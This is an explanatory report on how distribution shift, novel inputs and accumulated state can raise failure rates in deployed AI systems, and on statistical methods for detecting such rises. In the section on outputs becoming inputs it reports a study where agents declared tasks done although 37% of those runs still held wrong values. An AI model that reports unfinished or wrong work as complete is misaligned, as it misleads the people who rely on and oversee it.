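# Distribution shift and novelty as a cause of rising failure rates in deployed AI systems

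## Failure rates, distribution shift and novel inputs

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained or tested an AI system and the data it receives in use. If this difference grows over time, the system may fail more often. Anyone who operates a customer-support agent, a fraud detector or a self-driving car therefore has to know whether a system that passed its tests at launch is still as safe as it was then.

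In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) ask, "Does the system continue to work as intended?" They point out that tests before launch mostly take place in controlled settings and cannot cover the variety of real use. Checking after launch is also hard. Practitioners at NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and they lacked good reference answers to check outputs against. In live use, such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

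Good test results also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability holds only while the system and its conditions of use stay materially the same, and that any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects. These changes usually appear in a log, but a change in what customers ask about does not, so it can continue for a long time before anyone checks for it.

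### Failures, exposure and the failure rate

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook, leaves that decision to the engineer and the customer. For a chatbot, the obvious failure is a wrong answer, such as the inaccurate information about bereavement fares that led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Pan and colleagues also count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and even correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects that it has no support for an answer and hands the case to a human. An operator who counts these handovers as failures will get a higher failure rate from the same logs. Either convention can work if it is applied consistently, but changing the definition partway through a deployment will raise or lower the measured rate even if the system stays the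 same.

Exposure is the amount of use over which the operator counts failures. The unit may be requests, tasks, hours, miles or, for agents that operate other software, tool calls. A count of failures means little without exposure. If a system fails 100 times in January and 200 times in June, it may have got worse, or it may have handled twice as many requests. Pan and colleagues give an example from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Four companies reported 479 such events between December 2017 and November 2019, and their ranking by raw count differs from their ranking by events per mile.

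The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use at a given point in a deployment. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change from one moment to the next. In practice, an analyst divides the number of failures in a short period, perhaps a week, by the number of requests in that period. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also lists the names "hazard rate", "hazard function" and "force of mortality". According to NIST, "failure rate" and "hazard rate" strictly apply only to components that fail once and leave service permanently, while a system that recovers and continues has a "rate of occurrence of failures". The longer term would be correct for a support agent, which can fail one request and go on to the next, but the shorter one is acceptable as long as the unit of use is clear.

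Cumulative failure probability is something else: the chance that at least one failure has happened so far. Adams, in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short NASA note, separates the two with the example of a 100-year floodplain, land that floods on average once in a century. The chance of at least one flood in any ten-year period is about 9.5%, although the tenth year is no more dangerous than the first. For a system that handles separate requests, the arithmetic is brief. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, then a run of n requests passes without any failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

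1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Take a system that fails on 1.18% of requests and goes on doing so forever. The chance of at least one failure is about 69% after 100 requests and about 91% after 200, though nothing has got worse. A user who gets through the first 100 requests unharmed faces the same 69% over the next 100. (If failures come in clusters, because one bad document spoils a whole batch of answers, say, the independence assumption breaks and the percentages change, but the cumulative probability still cannot fall.)

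The longer practically any system runs, the more likely it is to have failed at least once, even if it is steadily improving. This is therefore not evidence of decline. To show decline, one has to show that the failure rate itself has risen, so that a request in month twelve is more likely to fail than a request in month one.

Engineers expect a machine's failure rate to rise eventually. NIST describes a "bathtub curve" that most products follow, in which the failure rate starts high as manufacturing defects show up, stays level for a long period, and then climbs as materials wear out. An AI model's weights do not wear out, so if its failure rate climbs, the cause must be in its inputs, in what it has stored, or in the tools and people around it.

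### Three clocks

A claim that the failure rate rises "over time" is incomplete unless it specifies how time is measured. It can be measured as calendar time, as amount of use, or as time since the last reset, when the operator restarted the system or cleared what it had stored. Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017) allows for amount of use by letting distance or cycles of operation replace time as the unit.

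The three can give very different readings. Suppose a support agent handles 10,000 requests a week and its operator wipes its memory every Monday morning. At the end of week 40, the calendar reads 40 weeks and the request counter reads 400,000, but the reset clock reads only seven days.

Some causes of failure depend on how much time has passed, and others on how much a system has been used. *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a fraud detector that developers trained before the pandemic and that might do badly afterwards because shopping patterns had changed. The detector would have become outdated even if it had been switched off throughout the pandemic. Stored clutter, by contrast, grows with use. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for agents with memory. Some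 of the decline they study comes from accumulation, as when similar entries pile up and crowd out the one that matters. The rest comes from particular events, such as a change in a fact or in the underlying model.

How much a reset achieves depends on what it restores. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), written for the US defence department, contrasts the assumption that repair returns a machine to a state "as good as new" with the assumption that it fixes one part and leaves the machine "as bad as old". An AI agent can fit both descriptions at once, because wiping its memory a year after launch may return the agent to its original state but does not reverse the changes in what customers ask it.

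### Shifts in the data

The National Research Council also warns that no system has a single true mean time between failures, because reliability depends on the conditions a system encounters and those conditions vary. For AI systems the conditions are largely the inputs, and a little notation helps to pin down how they can change. Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) in use differs from the one in training or testing. That distribution is a product of two parts,

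P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) describes how often each input turns up and P(y | x) describes which answer is right once the input is known. Either part can change.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs (or "covariates") changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. The right answer is still "dog", but the classifier was not trained on drawings.

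In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and a customer asks whether she can send back shoes she bought three weeks ago. The correct answer has changed from yes to no, but nothing in the wording of her question shows this, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could fail catastrophically, cautions that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions.

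Textbooks usually add label shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in how common each answer is while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Fraud might become rarer, for example, without fraudulent purchases looking any different. Where every input has exactly one right answer, label shift is a change in the mix of inputs, so covariate shift covers it. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking data sets, notes that actual shifts often involve all three types at once.

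"Concept drift" is another name for concept shift, but "model drift", as Stanford HAI uses it, refers to the drop in performance rather than the change in the data that causes it. The term is a little misleading, since the model itself may not have changed.

### Novel inputs

Distribution shift is a property of a whole body of data, while a novel input is a single input of a kind that was absent or very rare in training and testing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Another example is a European sign so rare that only a handful of training images contained it. This sign is within the conditions the car was designed for, but the car's software may not have learned it.

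Distribution shift and novel inputs can occur together, but either can occur without the other. A shop gets far more questions about returns after Christmas than in November, which is a covariate shift, but all of those questions may be of a familiar kind. A service that receives a small, steady number of odd requests meets novel inputs every week with no shift from one week to the next. The quantity to track is therefore the novelty share, the fraction of inputs in a period that are novel. Even a growing novelty share does not establish that the system will fail more often. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure. Much depends on how the system handles novel inputs.

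### Frozen models, stored state and ways to step back

A frozen model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same during deployment while the world around it changes.

The system around a frozen model can still change through accumulated state, which is whatever the system keeps from earlier use, such as conversation history, memory notes and files. This state can be helpful, or it can be out of date. Zhu and colleagues describe a personal planner that goes on enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. But long use is not harmful in itself. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that a frozen agent with an external memory of verdicts and corrections succeeded 2.6 times as often as a baseline that only looked things up in a fixed set of documents, when both ran on Mistral Large. The agent with memory also solved 22 of 84 tasks that had previously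 gone unsolved.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike the training data an input is and flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. The score measures unfamiliarity, which is only a proxy for error. DataEval distinguishes OOD detection from drift detection, which tests whether a whole batch of incoming data still matches the training data. A batch can pass that test and still contain a few very unusual inputs.

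A rollback returns a system, or part of it, to an earlier state or version. If the system's model is frozen, its weights haven't changed, so a rollback either restores earlier memory, files, instructions or tools, or replaces the model with a previous version. An operator makes a precautionary rollback when there are signs of raised risk, before any serious failure. A fallback is whatever takes a system's place when the operator holds it back, which may be a human, a simpler rule or, at worst, a stopped service.

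### The running example

An invented example can put numbers on most of these ideas. A company runs an AI support agent on a frozen model. The agent handles 10,000 requests a week, each either familiar or novel. A failure is a request that it answers wrongly or acts on in a way the company does not allow. The agent fails on 1% of familiar requests and 10% of novel ones, and both rates stay constant during the year. Only the novelty share changes, as new products and new kinds of customer arrive.

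| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per week | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate on familiar requests | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on novel requests | 10% | 10% |
| Novelty share | 2% | 12% |

The tenfold gap between familiar and novel requests is an assumption. An operator with a real system would have to measure it.

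## When novel inputs make failures more frequent, and when they do not

The support agent in the running example fails on 1% of familiar requests and 10% of novel ones. Its overall failure rate is the average of those two rates, weighted by how often each sort of request arrives:

failure rate = (1 − novelty share) × rate on familiar inputs + novelty share × rate on novel inputs.

At launch, 2% of requests are novel, so the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%, or 118 failures in a week of 10,000 requests. A year later, 12% of requests are novel and the rate is 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 10% = 2.08%, or 208 failures a week. Novel requests account for 20 of the 118 failures at launch and 120 of the 208 a year later.

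The formula does not depend on how the agent works. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) derives the same split for accuracy from the law of total probability, with one term for situations that the training data cover well and another for the rest. This split holds for any predictor, so an operator can dispute only the numbers that go into it.

The formula can also be written as

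failure rate = rate on familiar inputs + novelty share × (rate on novel inputs − rate on familiar inputs).

The gap in the example is nine percentage points, so each one-percentage-point increase in the novelty share adds nine failures a week. If there were no gap, the novelty share would not affect the number of failures.

Novelty can therefore raise the failure rate over time only if the share of novel inputs grows or the novel inputs become harder. In the example the share grows, but the rate would also reach 2.08% if the share stayed at 2% and the agent began failing on 55% of novel requests. Concept shift could raise the rate by the same amount without any change in the share or difficulty of novel inputs. If the shop's rules changed and the agent's failure rate on familiar requests went from 1% to 1.92%, the weekly total would again be 208 failures.

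### Novelty without a rise

A system that runs for long enough will eventually encounter strange inputs, but it doesn't follow that its failure rate must rise.

Suppose that the model is frozen, that it stores nothing between requests, and that the requests come from the same distribution P(x, y) every week. Then request number 1,000,000 is exactly as likely to be novel as request number 1, and exactly as likely to fail. With a constant novelty share of 2%, the agent meets about 10,400 novel requests in its first year and fails on about 1,040 of them. Its expected number of failures in week 52 is still 118, as it was in week 1. (The actual count will vary by chance, typically by about 11 in either direction.)

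Repeated exposure doesn't make an input less novel to a frozen model. If an unusual request arrives in March and again in June, it is novel both times, because the model learned nothing from it in March.

Novel inputs can cause a high failure rate without causing it to rise. Pal and colleagues point out that training data can cover much of a system's use poorly even when that use matches the training distribution, because any finite sample misses most of a long list of rare situations. A test for distribution shift would then correctly report no shift. They estimate that about 95% of use falls into situations with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. That figure depends heavily on how finely they divide the situations. In one of their sensor data sets, adding the tilt of the device and the intensity of movement to the activity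 label raised the number of distinct situations from 14 to 78. And with only 275 admissions spread over diagnosis codes, few codes could reach five cases. Their argument still holds, but I would not apply the 95% figure to another system.

### Why a system that learns should meet less novelty

If a system learns from each request it handles, each kind of request is new to it only once. *The Statistical Compass* gives the simplest version of the arithmetic.

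 If there are K equally common kinds of request, this 2026 text on statistics puts the chance that a particular kind is still unseen after n requests at

(1 − 1/K)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/K).

If requests come in 1,000 equally common kinds, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 37% after 1,000 requests and under 1% after 5,000.

Real requests are not equally common, and nobody has a complete list of the kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, copes with both problems. It puts the chance that the next item is of a new kind at about

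number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of items seen.

If 200 kinds of request have each appeared exactly once among 10,000 requests, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 200/10,000 = 2%. If a request picked at random from the log had arrived last, it would have been new only if the log held no other request of its kind. That is true of 200 of the 10,000 requests, or 2%, and the next request should have about the same chance of being new.

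The estimate is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of requests. For 10,000 requests, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a novelty share of 2% from one of 12%, but not always from one of 3%.

For a system that learns from its log, the estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind should fall as the log grows. Suppose that after two weeks the log holds 20,000 requests, including 240 kinds that appear only once. The estimated chance is then 1.2%, and if the agent handles every kind in the log as reliably as a familiar one, its failure rate falls from 1.18% to about 1.11%. A frozen model doesn't improve this way, because a kind that is new to the model stays new to it however often it appears in the log.

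This assumes that the system learns the right lesson from each case and drops it once it is out of date. The requests must also keep coming from one unchanging distribution, since a log of last year's requests contains nothing about a product that goes on sale next month.

### When the world or the users change

New products, rules and slang lead to requests that a frozen model never trained on. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Philip Koopman (2025) warns that every software update or change in a self-driving car's operating environment may invalidate the experience gathered before it.

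Some of these changes accumulate. In the running example, the novelty share rises by ten points in 52 weeks, or about 0.19 points a week. If quarterly retraining brought the share back to 2% each time, the share would peak at about 4.5% and the failure rate at about 1.4%. Other changes reverse, as when the Christmas rush ends, or when the company withdraws a product and the unusual questions about it stop.

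Use can also spread to new people and tasks while the world stays the same. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a later essay by Koopman on robotaxis, says that more vehicles driving more miles in more cities will meet more unusual situations. More miles in the same city bring more surprises in total but about the same number per mile, so the failure rate need not change. A new city can raise the rate because it has its own customs. Koopman's examples include parking chairs, which residents put out to reserve a space, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

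An average can hide this sort of spread. Suppose the support agent's existing customers still send 8,000 requests a week, 2% of them novel, while customers in a new country send 2,000, of which 52% are novel. The overall novelty share is 12% and the overall failure rate is 2.08%, as in the table. Existing customers still see a failure rate of 1.18%, while the new ones see 5.68%. The company could withdraw the agent from the new country without changing the service for existing customers.

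Users also adapt to the system. People who find an agent reliable may start to give it harder jobs, and attackers look for inputs on which it fails. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe an adversarial attack as an input that someone has modified to make a model fail with high confidence. Such attacks raise the failure rate on novel inputs even if the share of novel inputs stays the same. If half of the agent's 200 weekly novel requests were attacks that succeeded 90% of the time, its overall failure rate would rise from 1.18% to 1.98%. Because a frozen model doesn't learn from attacks, one that works today will keep working until someone blocks it.

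### When outputs come back as inputs

A deployed AI system can help create the novel inputs it later faces. Suppose an AI support agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date. A week later the customer writes back, angry about a promise the company never made, and the agent faces a conversation unlike any in its tests.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes persist when agents change files and databases. Their agents used tools to look up values and fill in grids, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's own tool had confirmed as set. The tasks were artificial, so this proportion does not indicate how often the same thing happens in a business.

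The researchers then froze 319 runs just after an error and had another model take over. When they added a note with the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. When they instead edited the history to show the first agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid, the score fell from 50% to 44%. Correcting an agent's history does not fix the errors in its work, and the next task may start from those errors.

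### How one error leads to another

The same loop can operate within a single task. In imitation learning, a developer records an expert, such as a driver, and trains a model to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the model chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, over a task of T steps, the number of mistakes can grow with εT², rather than the roughly εT one might expect.

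The reason is that ε describes the expert's situations, and the model may not stay in them. A good driver keeps to the road, so the recordings contain few views from the verge. One wrong turn of the wheel puts the model on the verge, where it has had no training and may well choose wrongly again. In the worst case it never gets back, and every later step is a mistake. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 mistakes. As long as εT is small, the chance of a first error at any given step is roughly ε, so the expected total is about

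ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is of the order of εT². With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, a model that recovered immediately from every error would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average, while a model that never recovered would make about 5. If the task were twice as long, the first figure would double to 0.2 and the second would almost quadruple, to about 19. The total obviously cannot exceed the number of steps, which is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

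In this worst case, the failure rate rises within each task, from 0.1% at the first step to about 9.5% at the hundredth, then resets when the next task begins. A service that runs thousands of separate 100-step tasks will therefore have the same average failure rate in December as in January, unless users start to set longer tasks or errors carry over from one task to the next.

How close a real agent comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that if one wrong action never adds more than u to the cost of the rest of the task, the extra cost is at most uεT. For this bound, ε must be the error rate in situations that the model itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, aims to lower that error rate. The model performs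 the task, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the model reached, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and retrains the model.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that even when a model learns from recordings alone, its shortfall in reward relative to the expert need not grow quadratically with T. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. For a given number of recordings, the shortfall grows only linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one set of rules serves every step, and some model in the class under consideration matches the expert exactly. In a simulated walking task, this shortfall as a proportion of the total reward did not grow as the task got longer. Quadratic growth can remain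 when the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues also accept that learning from recordings is probably unstable in practice. An operator also has no easy way to check that a perfect imitator exists.

In a related effect, language models can become less accurate when the record of their earlier turns contains errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, so that neither missing knowledge nor bad planning could explain a failure. They then planted wrong answers in that record. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including the larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also disputes the idea that errors compound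 uniformly, arguing that if they did, sampling several answers and taking the most common one would help little.

Training on artificial mistakes seems to be a poor substitute for training on real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models remained poor at correcting their own errors, which differed from the inserted ones, and often repeated the original mistake even after detecting it. DAgger avoids this mismatch by training the model on situations that its own actions produced.

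### The long tail of rare events

If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of request, a learning system stops encountering new kinds after a few thousand requests. Driving, however, keeps producing new situations. Koopman describes its rare events as a "heavy tail", meaning there are huge numbers of them, each too unlikely to appear in the training data, but together too frequent to ignore.

If 100,000 kinds of rare event each occur once in 10 million miles, a car will meet one of them every 100 miles on average. A team that fixes how the car handles 1,000 kinds has dealt with 1% of the problem. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* adds that rare problems differ in kind, so fixing one does not fix the others. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach an acceptable level of safety.

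Many of these events involve only familiar objects. Any decent training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross if need be, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. The novelty is in the combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that industry safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards, an approach that works less well when the list of hazards is endless.

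A heavy tail explains why a failure rate stays above zero and falls so slowly, but not why it would rise. A rise still requires new cities, a changing world or one of the other routes. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and holds that a self-driving car without an equipment fault has by definition met one whenever it makes a mistake. Under that definition novelty explains every error, so no record of errors could count against that explanation. Testing whether novelty causes failures requires deciding which inputs are novel before looking at which ones failed.

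### Many copies, one surprise

Novel inputs may arrive together, although the arithmetic so far has treated them as arriving one at a time. Koopman urges robotaxi companies to plan for a power cut, when many cars would meet the same unusual situation at once and all send requests for help to their remote human assistants, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

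Correlation among novel inputs can leave the average failure rate unchanged but make the worst week worse. If 2% of requests are novel every week, the support agent receives 10,400 novel requests a year and fails 6,136 times, or 118 times a week. If half of the novel requests instead arrive in a single week, after a faulty product update, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 51, the yearly total is still 6,136, but the bad week has 568 failures and the others about 109 each. A support team staffed to correct 118 failures a week could keep up in the other 51 weeks but would be overwhelmed in the bad one.

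An operator who looked only at the bad week might conclude that the agent was getting worse, when its failure rate was about to return to its earlier level.

### Does broad training make novelty rare?

Models trained on a large part of the internet were trained on far more varied data than the narrow classifiers on which much of this theory is based, so perhaps very little is novel to them. The best-controlled evidence concerns CLIP, an image model trained on web images and their captions. It did unusually well on sketches, paintings and other images that models trained on photographs tend to misclassify.

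*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP was accurate simply because it had trained on images that closely resembled the test images. Retraining the model without those images reduced its accuracy only slightly, which suggested that broad training had taught it something more general.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that removing near-copies of the sketches in that test had left millions of other sketches and paintings in the training data. They built a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions, then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs. This version did noticeably worse on renditions, so much of the original model's apparent skill with unfamiliar styles came from having seen those styles in training.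 *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that variety in the training data does help with unseen styles, but models that have seen similar images still do better.

In terms of the formula, then, broad training works mostly by lowering the novelty share and only partly by lowering the failure rate on what is still novel. This is a real benefit, but it is mainly a benefit at launch. If broader training cut the support agent's initial novelty share from 2% to 0.5%, its failure rate would start at about 1.05% instead of 1.18%. If new products then added the same ten points over the year, the rate would still climb by 0.9 points, to about 1.95%. No amount of training data from before the launch will contain the returns policy of a product that did not yet exist. (The company can put the policy in the agent's instructions, of course, but then somebody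 has to notice that it is missing.)

### Unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult

The 10% failure rate on novel requests is an average, and it may cover very different cases. Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures in a standard set of small images and measured a classifier's accuracy on them. It was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% when they doubled the brightness factor, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. The pictures with the doubled factor were already unlike the training data, but the classifier got about four out of five of them right. It also got about 6% of the unaltered pictures wrong.

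A model's scope, the set of inputs on which it is correct, only partly overlaps with its training distribution. A classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" will fail on every picture of a frog. But according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), a rare case may be easy even if developers never saw it, while a pedestrian who is mostly hidden from view is hard to detect however much training data there is.

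The failure rate also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. Mishandling a strange question about gift wrapping counts the same as sending a routine refund to the wrong account. Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each poorly covered situation by its consequences, but the operator has to supply the weights.

In the running example, the forecast rise to 2.08% assumes that the new kinds of request are as hard for the agent as the earlier novel ones. If the additional novel requests were questions about new products that the agent answered as reliably as familiar ones, novel requests would still grow from 2% to 12% of the total, but the failure rate at the end of the year would still be 1.18%.

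## Measuring whether the failure rate is rising

The running example is constructed so that the support agent's failure rate rises from 1.18% to 2.08% in a year. The operator of a real agent has only logs, complaints and some graded answers from which to judge whether the rate has changed. It helps to choose the method before looking at the failures, because the same records can show a rise or a fall depending on the method.

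### What to count, and against what

The operator should first write down what counts as a failure and, if that definition has to change, regrade the old cases under the new one. It should also count serious failures separately, because a fall in trivial errors could otherwise hide a rise in dangerous ones. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling collisions with the far more common events in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity.

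Exposure must cover the same period and the same part of the service as the failures. Collections of AI incident reports rarely include exposure data, so Pan and colleagues use such reports to classify causes and not to calculate rates.

Evaluators should plot the failure rate against a measure of time that matches the suspected cause, because the wrong measure can hide a rise. Suppose a company wipes an agent's memory every Monday, and the agent's failure rate climbs steadily from 1% just after the wipe to 2% by Sunday. Weekly averages would stay at 1.5% all year, and the rise would appear only in a chart of the failure rate by days since the last wipe.

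### Late labels and unfinished runs

Many failures come to light only when a customer complains, which may take weeks. Suppose customers report half of the agent's failures within the week and the rest over the following month. If the agent is failing 208 times a week at the end of the year, only 104 failures will have been reported for the latest week, fewer than the 118 at launch. This delay makes recent weeks look better than they were. The remedy is to count only failures reported within, say, five weeks of the request and to leave out any week that is not yet five weeks old, although the trend line will then end more than a month ago.

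Other failures go unreported because the customer believed the wrong answer or gave up. Complaint habits can also change while the agent stays the same. The company can avoid both problems by having people grade a random sample of requests under fixed rules, without knowing the date of each request, but the sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1.18% from one of 2.08% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to grade about 3,100 requests from each period. With 500 from each, it would expect about 6 failures in the first sample and 10 in the second, and chance could easily produce that difference.

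Long tasks also make the failure rate harder to measure, because some runs stop before they fail or finish. Statisticians call these runs censored. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default*, a text on credit risk, notes that dropping censored cases biases the rate one way and counting them as non-failures biases it the other.

Suppose an agent starts 100 tasks that should each take 24 hours. Twenty fail, after five hours on average, and users stop the other 80 after ten hours on average for reasons unrelated to failure. The runs total 20 × 5 + 80 × 10 = 900 hours, so the failure rate is 20/900, or about 2.2% per hour. Dropping the stopped runs would leave 20 failures in 100 hours, a rate nine times too high. Counting them as successes would suggest that the agent completes 80% of 24-hour tasks, when a constant failure rate of 2.2% per hour implies about 59%.

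The calculation works only if users' reasons for stopping are unrelated to the risk of failure. If they stop runs that seem to be going wrong, 2.2% is too low.

Censoring also affects a well-known measure of AI progress. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Its task times leave out people's failed attempts, often because the failure had nothing to do with the task (METR, 2026). Treating a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would make the measured times longer.

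### The Weibull shape

With the records in order, the analyst can fit a curve that lets the failure rate change. For the time until a first failure, the usual choice is the Weibull distribution. It puts the chance of getting to time t without a failure at

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

which corresponds to a failure rate at time t of

(k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1).

The scale λ is the time by which about 63% of runs have failed. The failure rate falls with time if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. Each doubling of the time t multiplies the rate by 2^(k−1), so the rate drops by about 24% at k = 0.6 and doubles at k = 2. IEEE's *Weibull distribution* associates a shape below 1 with early defects and a shape above 1 with wear. The direction also matters for timing rollbacks, since a reset achieves little if the rate is already falling. A single k cannot describe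 a rate that falls and then rises, as in the bathtub curve.

The support agent fails over 100 times a week and carries on, so the time to its first failure matters little. ReliaWiki's *Repairable Systems Analysis* explains that a lifetime distribution such as the Weibull generally does not suit a system like this, and that engineers often use a power-law process instead. NIST's *NHPP power law* gives the expected number of failures by time t as at^b and the failure rate as abt^(b−1). The exponent b plays much the same role as k, and values below 1 mean the failure rate is falling. But when b is above 1, the modeled rate starts at zero, so the model poorly describes an agent that fails on 1.18% of requests in its first week.

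### Counting failures against exposure

For weekly or monthly counts, a regression is usually more practical. It treats the number of failures in week t as a Poisson count, the kind that arises when events happen independently at a given rate, with an expected value of

requests in week t × e^(α + βt).

Here e^α is the failure rate at the start and β is the slope, so the rate changes by a factor of e^β each week. Because the formula includes the number of requests, extra failures that come only from extra traffic do not count as a rise in the failure rate.

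In the running example β is about 0.011, so the rate grows by about 1.1% a week. If the company knew of every failure, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.0007 and the trend would be obvious. If it graded only 200 requests a week, it would find about three failures and the standard error would be about 0.005. The slope would then be just over two standard errors from zero, which is barely enough to call it a rise.

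Even that may be too optimistic. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but real failure counts tend to vary more, because one bad document or faulty update can cause dozens of failures at once. This is called overdispersion. To measure it, the analyst squares the difference between each week's observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, adds up the results and divides the total by the number of weeks minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, φ, is about 1 for true Poisson counts. A "quasi-Poisson" analysis keeps the same slope but multiplies its standard error by √φ. If φ were 2 in the graded sample, the standard error would rise to about 0.007, and the company could no longer distinguish its real rise from chance.

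An analyst who knows how failures cluster can instead resample whole clusters. METR (2026) computes its confidence intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The intervals can be very wide. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

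An alarm that checks the failure rate every week needs stricter limits than a single fit at the end of a quarter, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Self-driving cars in California

Pan and colleagues applied this regression to the 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) in California over the two years to November 2019. The exposure is each company's monthly mileage, and each slope is the monthly change in the log of the disengagement rate.

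| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Slope | φ | Standard error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with roughly 190,000 for Pony AI. Raw counts can also mislead about the trend. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, but if its mileage had grown by 10% a month, its monthly count would have risen by about 2%. Cruise would have appeared to be getting worse on a chart of events alone.

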